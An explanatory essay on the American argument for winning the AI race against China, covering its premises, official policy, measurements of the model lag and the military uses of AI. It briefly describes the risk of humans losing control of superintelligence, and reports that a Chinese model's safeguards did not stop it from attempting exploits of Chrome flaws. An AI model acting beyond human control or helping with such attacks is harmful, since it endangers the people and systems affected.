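# The AI race argument for American leadership, and whether concentrating AI capability in one country changes the strategic balance

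## What is the argument that America must win the AI race?

The race argument is that the United States should develop artificial intelligence (AI) faster than its rivals, above all China, because the leading country will gain lasting military, economic and political advantage. Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations, members of Congress from both parties and some heads of AI companies have made versions of it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues against racing, quotes him in its account of how the idea of a race took hold. In September 2026, President Donald Trump used the argument to reject calls from within the industry for a slower pace.

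### Basic terms

The contest is mainly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. American examples include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A developer trains such a model by processing enormous amounts of data on specialised chips in data centres, and needs more chips to run the finished model for users. This computing power is usually called compute. Training produces the model's parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model behaves. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, and anyone with the hardware can run and modify them.

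Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as large as the one between people and field mice. AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence, because if AI systems did the research that improves AI, each generation could build a better successor. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and they disagree about whether it will happen.

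Official American usage has blurred these terms. In September 2026, the White House said that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Trump told a Pacific summit that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was talking about AI in general. Below, "superintelligence" keeps its technical sense.

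### The premises

Officials seldom set the argument out in full. Written as steps, it runs as follows:

1. The United States leads in AI.
2. Leadership in AI becomes military, economic and political power.
3. The United States can keep its lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.
5. Therefore speed comes before caution.

Trump often makes the factual claim that the United States leads in AI. "Right now, we're substantially number one", he told CNBC in July 2026, according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). How large the lead is, and in which areas, are separate questions. Without a lead, the United States would have no advantage to protect or use, but it would still have the same reason to race.

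The argument that AI leadership brings power rests partly on history. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points to the Industrial Revolution, which made coal, steel and oil production part of military success. In the Second World War, American factories switched to building tanks and aircraft, and at the height of the war Allied factories were producing more than 3.5 times as many as the Axis powers. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, applied the same reasoning to AI at a Senate hearing in June 2026. He said the leading nation would set the terms of the world's economy and hold the military advantage. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes support from both parties at that hearing for keeping the American lead.

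This link has a modest and an extreme version, and speakers often switch between them. In the modest version, AI makes a country richer and better armed, as steel did. The wartime precedent supports this version, though it also shows that production mattered because armies used what the factories made. In the extreme version, the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough that it could impose its will on all rivals. No industrial precedent supports this version, which depends on how far and how fast AI progresses.

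America's hope of keeping its lead rests mainly on computing power, because chips are harder to copy than ideas. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China, covered the whole chain of AI technology in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays CNBC's account, the commission found that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei still trail Nvidia and that a significant gap in computing power remains. The commission attributed the gap mainly to American export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or models to certain countries.

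The strongest language comes at the fourth step. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that if China pulled ahead of the United States in AI, "nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the "superhero" and China as the "supervillain", and that Banks spoke at the same event of a "moral race". These statements combine the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse for the United States with the claim that it would be worse for everyone. Almost any American strategist would grant the first. The second concerns the two political systems and how each would use its power, and a government in Jakarta or Brasília could accept the first claim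 without accepting the second.

Bessent also stated the conclusion briefly, saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," as reported in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. China's foreign ministry gave his forecast some support that same September when it dismissed calls to slow frontier models, arguing that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. Even so, concluding that America must move quickly requires assumptions that the four premises do not supply.

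One assumption behind the argument is that going faster widens the lead. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an analysis first published by The Conversation, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts this. Chinese firms have perhaps a tenth of American computing power, and they make up for it through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a more advanced one. Sheehan compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it. If he is right, China would speed up or slow down along with the United States. The other assumption is that racing is less dangerous than coming second. Rendall and colleagues disagree, warning that a rival could overtake the United States anyway, that the competition could start a war, or that humans could lose control of AI far more intelligent than they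 are.

The policies that people draw from the argument therefore depend on different parts of it:

- Export controls need a lead that restrictions can prolong. They do not need superintelligence.
- A crash programme to reach AGI first needs a durable lead and the extreme version of the link to power. If rivals could copy the result within months, the prize would be small for the cost.
- Promoting American AI abroad needs the modest version of that link and the belief that Chinese influence would be worse. It does not need a lasting technical lead, and it matters more where models are easy to copy.
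- Rejecting safety rules for the sake of speed needs nearly everything: that leadership brings great power, that a Chinese lead would be worse, that the rules would slow America more than China, and that the risks of haste are the smaller ones.

### Three contests under one name

The phrase "whoever wins AI" is ambiguous because officials use "race" for at least three contests, and a country could lead in one while trailing in another.

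Most people think of the AI race as a contest to build the best model. It is measured by the national lead, the gap between the best AI capability in one country and the best in its nearest rival, usually given in months. A second contest is for the widest adoption of AI throughout an economy, a government or a military. It is measured by how many firms, hospitals and army units use AI, and by what they gain from it. The third is for influence abroad, which a country gains when others build on its models, chips and technical standards.

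The official web summary of the Trump administration's strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, separates three goals: having the most powerful AI systems in the world, leading in their application, and getting other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. It adds that economic growth ultimately comes from how a technology is used. The full text identifies slow adoption as the current bottleneck, particularly in large, established organisations, and gives health care as an example. This emphasis on adoption fits poorly with speeches that treat the next model as decisive.

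A country could have the best AI model in the world while its own offices run its rival's models. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. It found no American open-weight alternative that could match them on both price and performance. The committee regards this as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and compares it to the case of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms manufacturers. American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying their equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and it worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars.

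### The official argument, 2021 to 2026

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the argument its first full official statement. Congress created the independent commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. One of its goals was for America to lead China by at least two generations in advanced microelectronics.

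Within eighteen months the goal had grown from a fixed lead to the largest possible one. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that this was no longer enough. It had to maintain as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Sullivan was speaking of chips, the main input to AI, and not of AI models themselves. But a government that wants the largest possible lead has no point at which it can stop, as it would with a fixed lead, and it gains as much from slowing its rival as from advancing. Within weeks, the administration imposed broad restrictions on chip sales to China.

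The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission changed the goal again in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote its recommendation that the government create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The name refers to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The recommendation introduced into an official document the idea that the race has a finish line, a capability that one country reaches before the other.

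The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. Its argument is closer to an economic one than to the case for building the atomic bomb first. It holds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan therefore calls for faster building of data centres and power supply, exports of American AI to allies, tighter enforcement of chip controls and the removal of rules that hinder developers. It defends the repeal of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which it describes as the forerunner of an onerous regulatory regime. But it also proposes research into how AI models work internally, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and investment in biosecurity.

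In September 2026, Trump used the argument to answer calls for a slowdown in AI development. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). A day later he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on his social network, Truth Social. In the same post, quoted at length in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he also said that only China is happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and that the one guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

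The administration's tone softened in the autumn. Trump told CBS that he did not mind guardrails, provided that they did not leave America in "a deep second position", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). He wrongly added that China had no such restrictions; Beijing imposed its first major AI regulations in 2021. Bessent had said in September that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. By 10 November he was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models and warn each other of serious incidents, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,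 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the agreement commits either country to developing AI more slowly.

All these documents present China as America's main rival, technology as the deciding factor in that rivalry, and an American lead as the goal. Sullivan, now out of office, still calls technology the central front of the competition in *The Tech High Ground* (2026).

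Officials' aims for that lead have shifted from a margin in chips to the largest possible margin, then to AGI, and then to dominance across the whole industry. Their approach to caution has also changed. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively to keep it from becoming a conflict. Trump's approach in July 2026 was to have some guardrails but "do as little as possible". On diplomacy, Bessent's November speech is closer to Sullivan's position than to what Bessent himself said in September. The two administrations still differ widely on rules for American developers.

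### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan later helped to write the most systematic account of what the argument takes for granted. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that Foreign Affairs published on 27 January, hold that every confident AI policy hides a guess about the future. Tal Feldman, the co-author, built AI systems for the American government before he studied law. They ask three questions and allow two answers to each:

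- Does progress lead to superintelligence, or does it stay "bounded and jagged", with impressive results in some fields, weak ones in others, and limits that hold for a long time?
- Is it easy or hard for a rival to catch up after a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances cheaply?

The answers combine into eight worlds, each with its own best policy.

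| Progress | Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows; explore mutual restraint with China |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Move at a measured pace, guard the frontier, and give allies secure access |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare the country for AI-enabled attacks |
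| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences and safeguards, or to block others |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily in research and manufacturing; push adoption at home and abroad |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety, accountability and shared prosperity |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Compete for adoption abroad, with public finance and open models |
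| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment; make trusted systems the global default |

The same measure can be essential in one world and useless in another. Where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would extend export controls to every layer of the chip supply chain and harden data centres against theft. Where progress is bounded and copying is easy, secrecy has little benefit. It may then be better to publish or widely license safe versions of American models, and export controls could even hurt the effort to spread them. A restraint agreement with China would be fragile in the first world, because each side could gain so much by cheating. It might become more viable if superintelligence were easy to copy, because both governments would have to fear its spread to rogue states and terrorists.

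The table supports moving fast in fewer circumstances than the speeches do. In all four worlds where China is racing, the essay argues that the United States should keep up at the frontier. In the other four, the United States is under less pressure, and if superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, the country could hold back unilaterally so that safety work keeps pace. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on a judgement about China's intentions, which could change. According to the essay, China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

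Sullivan and Feldman assign no probabilities to their worlds. They advise officials to choose the most likely one as a base case, test each policy against it, and hedge against the most dangerous. This is a sensible procedure, but officials could still use it to justify racing as a hedge, because the most dangerous world is also the one that calls for a crash programme. Preparing for that world might help bring it about if Beijing took the preparations as proof that the race had begun.

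The essay also includes American advantage over China in its definition of success, so it cannot test whether a Chinese lead would be worse. It has no separate axis for whether anyone could control a superintelligence. It discusses loss of control as a risk to manage and suggests that a later version might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that this distinction has to come at the start, because a country that won the race and then lost control of what it had built would have gained no lead.

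## How far ahead is the United States?

The United States leads in AI, as the race argument assumes, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. In 2026 most evaluators placed the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. America's advantage in computing power is much larger. China generates more electricity, leads in research papers and robots, and has more companies that can build a strong model.

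### Chips, money, people and electricity

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. Later estimates are higher than this five-to-one ratio. Sheehan's is about ten to one, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from late 2026, gives roughly sixteen to one. The three estimates may be based on different measures, so they do not prove that the ratio tripled in eighteen months.

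A count of the chips inside China would also miss those that Chinese firms have rented in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on these rentals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Reuters then reported that Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

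American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal. The figure in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index is $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Neither total measures Chinese state spending. American developers also earn far more from customers. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

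The gap is smaller in the number of notable models. Segal counts 40 American, 15 Chinese and three European models for 2024, while the 2026 AI Index lists 50 American and 30 Chinese. This measure favors countries that produce many good models and does not show which country has the best one.

China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but many of them work in America. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. That research covers people who had already emigrated, so it cannot show how many of the next generation will stay in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more do. For now, American laboratories are larger and pay better. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and salaries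 at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of American ones.

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian discounts this advantage partly because industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply and China has less electricity per person. But the per-person figure matters little to a data centre, which needs a large supply in one place. Qian argues more convincingly that electricity is useful for AI only where there are chips to run on it. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it does not replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

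Qian doubts that the Chinese government's extensive data collection helps the country's AI developers, though some commentators say it gives China better data. American and Chinese developers train their models mostly on the same internet content, which is largely Western, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Recent gains have come increasingly from specialised training data, which Chinese laboratories still have to buy.

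China leads in research output, with 41% of top papers in the AI Index, and in the number of capable developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated Moonshot AI's November 2025 model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the model trailed the leading American ones, but that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching China's own frontier. An American policy that held back one of these companies would leave the others in place.

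### The lead in models

Evaluators usually express a lead in months by looking backwards. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, scored at least as high. In June 2026, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures the age of the capability that GLM-5.2 had matched, so it does not predict how long an open-weight model would need to reach 60.

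Epoch AI, a research institute, combines models' results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. In data through about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI published a second comparison, between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. Since January, the open-weight models had lagged by four months on average, and by 8 points on the index.

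Those two figures do not match at the usual rate of progress. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates. Four months is a third of a year, so the expected gap is

14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7, or about 5 points.

This is roughly the distance between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). An 8-point gap would correspond to almost seven months.

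One reason for the mismatch is that the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The first American model to score higher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had come out five months earlier with 153.5, about 2 points more. American developers then added about 6 points at roughly the long-run rate, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4 on 23 April. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind by date and nearly 8 points behind by score.

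The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, which is wider than either gap. Errors that affect all models alike would cancel out in a comparison, but a one-month difference between two estimates still means very little.

CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its method comes from school examinations, in which statisticians estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. If model *i* has capability θ*ᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty δ*ⱼ*, the probability that the model solves the task is

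*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this equation to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of five fields, and V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5.

The distance to the newest American model was considerable. On CAISI's scale V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. A task that V4 Pro solved half the time would therefore be one that GPT-5.5 solved more than nine times in ten. A selection of the individual results shows how unevenly the gap falls:

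| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |

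Britain's AI Security Institute tested cyber capability only. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

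AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it did not persist through a long task. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the Chinese models, so their true lag may be slightly smaller.

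### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag vary even for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks, and eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation. On AISI's simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was already behind the cyber frontier when it was released.

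One reason is that once a benchmark is public, its questions or close imitations can enter a model's training data, by design or by accident. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro came within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the well-known public tests in mathematics, science and software. It trailed by more than 30 points on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, and on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks more broadly and concludes that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

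According to the same analysis, testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor set-up could make the models look worse than they are. A poor set-up is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark. It also chose its tests before it saw the results. These precautions matter because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls.

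Tests also measure different skills. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, the building of what users see on a website. That ranking came from Arena, where people choose between competing answers. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the same model as significantly below the American frontier. In AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was a real advance on earlier Chinese models and did well in front-end coding, but neither fact shows that it had closed the gap in other fields.

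Percentages cause more confusion because they depend on the test as much as on the models. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 3%, down from 15% early in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The figure came from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Stanford's AI Index had reported a gap of 2.7% in April. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting a gap of 28% on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Strong models score closer together on a test they all nearly pass than on a harder one. Converting a percentage gap into months also requires knowing how fast scores on that test rise.

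The gap between open-weight and closed models is also different from the gap between China and America. A closed Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max counts towards China's position but not the open-weight one, while an open-weight American model does the reverse. The distinction made little difference in spring 2026, because the open-weight Kimi K2.6 outscored Qwen 3.6 Max on Epoch's index. If China's best developers stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag would grow even if China had not fallen further behind.

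Public tests also do not cover unreleased models. Suppose an American company finishes a model and tests it for three months before release. A Chinese company reaches the same capability seven months after the American model was finished, but releases its own model after one month. The public would see a lag of five months, when the true lag was seven. If the Chinese company instead held its model back longer than the American company did, the public lag would be longer than the true one. Outsiders do not know how long developers in either country hold back their best models, so every figure here is a lag between public releases.

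It is hard to say whether the lead is growing or shrinking, because the measured gap depends on when it is measured and which capabilities are tested. It falls whenever a Chinese developer releases a strong model and rises when an American one does. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) notes that Epoch's estimate of the general lag for open-weight models grew from three months to four over a similar period. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and in November Tom's Hardware reported that the overall lag might reach nine months as chips and access to American models became scarcer. Two other recent estimates, from 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down,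 what happens to Chinese AI?*, are between six and seven months, which is close to Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025 and is the most reasonable single figure for late 2026.

### What a lead of a few months means in practice

For much commercial work, a model that is several months old is good enough. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks and longer independent jobs that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. In their view, by contrast, no one was using DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it caused a shock in January 2025.

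Price can matter more to such customers than slightly better performance. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones and performed worse. By 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In AISI's simulated network, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

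On the hardest tasks, the same lag can separate success from failure, which a difference in average scores would not reveal. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The strongest American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

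The American models had their safeguards switched off for that test, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a user with harmful aims, the gap between the American and Chinese models that will help may therefore be smaller than the gap between the two countries' best models.

The same lag in months also represents a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch found that models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a four-month lag would be 2 points. If progress doubled from its present rate to 28 points a year, the same lag would be more than 9 points. A country could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability kept growing.

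American policymakers have not settled how large a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington, she got no clear answer, though they implied that they wanted as large a lead as possible. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. Amodei argues in his September essay that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow by more than that. Estimates of the lead range from four to nine months, so the limit is uncertain by more than a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that China would keep its pace if America slowed, which Sheehan's comparison with a water skier puts in doubt.

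A lead in months measures only the gap between the two countries' best models, not how much work each country can do with them. If China matched the best American model, the United States could still run many more copies, serve more users and do more experiments, because it has at least five times as much computing power.

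## How does an AI lead become military power?

An AI lead becomes military power when armed forces use better models to find targets, plan operations, guide weapons, design new ones or break into computer networks. A cyber unit could put a new model to work within weeks because the attack is software, while a new weapon takes years to design, buy and issue to troops. All these uses require the government to have the model. In 2026 the Pentagon shut one of America's leading developers out of its supply chain after a dispute over what the military could do with its models.

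Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI and International Security*, one of the broadest surveys of the subject, for OpenAI, which supplies models to the Pentagon and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that frontier AI matters to national security. They interviewed senior American officials, most of them retired, and the heads of weapons laboratories. From these interviews they identified several functions of statecraft that frontier models could change: scientific research, awareness of what rivals are doing, planning, forecasting and the efficient use of resources. They expect the largest effects to be indirect, as with the marine chronometer. Its makers intended it for commercial navigation, but because it let ships fix their longitude, European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them. None of the interviewees was confident of predicting what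 AI would do.

### Intelligence and targeting

Armies and spy agencies collect more images, intercepted messages and documents than their analysts can review. An AI model can translate and sort this material, connect a phone call to a vehicle in a photograph, and suggest what to strike. A better model should find more and make fewer mistakes, if it has the data.

Models might also infer secrets that no one has leaked. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a closed meeting, from technological secrets, such as how a weapon works. A good enough model might approximate social secrets from patterns in people's behaviour and rediscover technological ones from physics. American forces would be exposed as well. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the OpenAI team that enemies could find those forces through patterns in their operations.

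Governments already use AI in military operations. American intelligence agencies warned in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support its operations in the Iran war. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces may also have used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

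These reports are evidence that armed forces have used AI, but they don't establish that it affected the results. The operation against Maduro might have succeeded without Claude. To show that AI changed an outcome, an investigator would have to compare similar operations planned with and without it, and armed forces rarely publish the records needed to do so.

Better analysis also has limits. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, described several around 2020. In *Policy Roundtable*, he, Kahn and Ruhl warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's judgement and so missing its errors. An enemy can also plant false data for a model to learn from. An army that finds ten times as many targets still needs people to check them and weapons to hit them.

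### Command decisions

Commanders could use AI to compare plans and foresee an opponent's replies. Pruet and colleagues describe this in terms of a planning horizon, the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably judge the consequences. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out to be mistakes only *d* decisions later. If American planners can see *p*₁ decisions ahead and Chinese planners *p*₂, the Americans can set a trap that the Chinese will not notice whenever

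*p*₂ < *d* ≤ *p*₁.

A small lead in planning could be worthless in most situations and very valuable in a few. Suppose the Americans can see 12 decisions ahead and the Chinese 10. The Chinese would see an American trap that closes after 8 decisions, and neither side could plan one that closes after 15, but one that closes after 11 would work. Pruet and colleagues suggest that moving supplies and supply routes is one activity where such traps occur.

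This is a hypothesis about how planning works, and no battlefield evidence supports it yet. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the games in which computers first beat people have known rules and a fixed set of moves, while commanders in war work with incomplete and often deliberately false information. Their point about false information still holds, but part of their criticism is out of date because they were describing systems that developers had to train separately for each game, and today's general-purpose models are far more flexible.

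The Pentagon's Agent Network project is developing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its scope runs from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano's analysis for the National Defense University, argues that the Pentagon's wider adoption of commercial models changes who has the authority to make decisions.

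### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Onboard software can keep a drone on course after jamming cuts the link to its pilot, and can let one person direct many drones at once. Ukraine has shown how an army can build AI into drone operations and adapt it during the fighting. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the United States is still learning in this area. But people still fly many of Ukraine's drones, so it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to AI.

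A lead in frontier models probably helps less in weapons and field equipment than in any other use. Those models run in data centres, whereas a drone needs software small enough for its onboard chip. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access only through the cloud, so the military cannot build the company's models into weapons, sensors or field equipment. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA, which is meant to produce AI that works when an enemy disrupts communications, but the project is at an early stage.

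Frontier models can contribute indirectly, for example by writing code for drones or producing outputs that a smaller model learns to imitate. After that, military strength depends on how many drones a country can build. China, which leads in robots, could have weaker frontier models and still field a larger drone force.

Weapons that recognise objects can also be deceived. Horowitz and colleagues describe how MIT researchers altered a model turtle so that a computer vision system reliably classified it as a rifle. An enemy would try the reverse and make its weapons look like something harmless.

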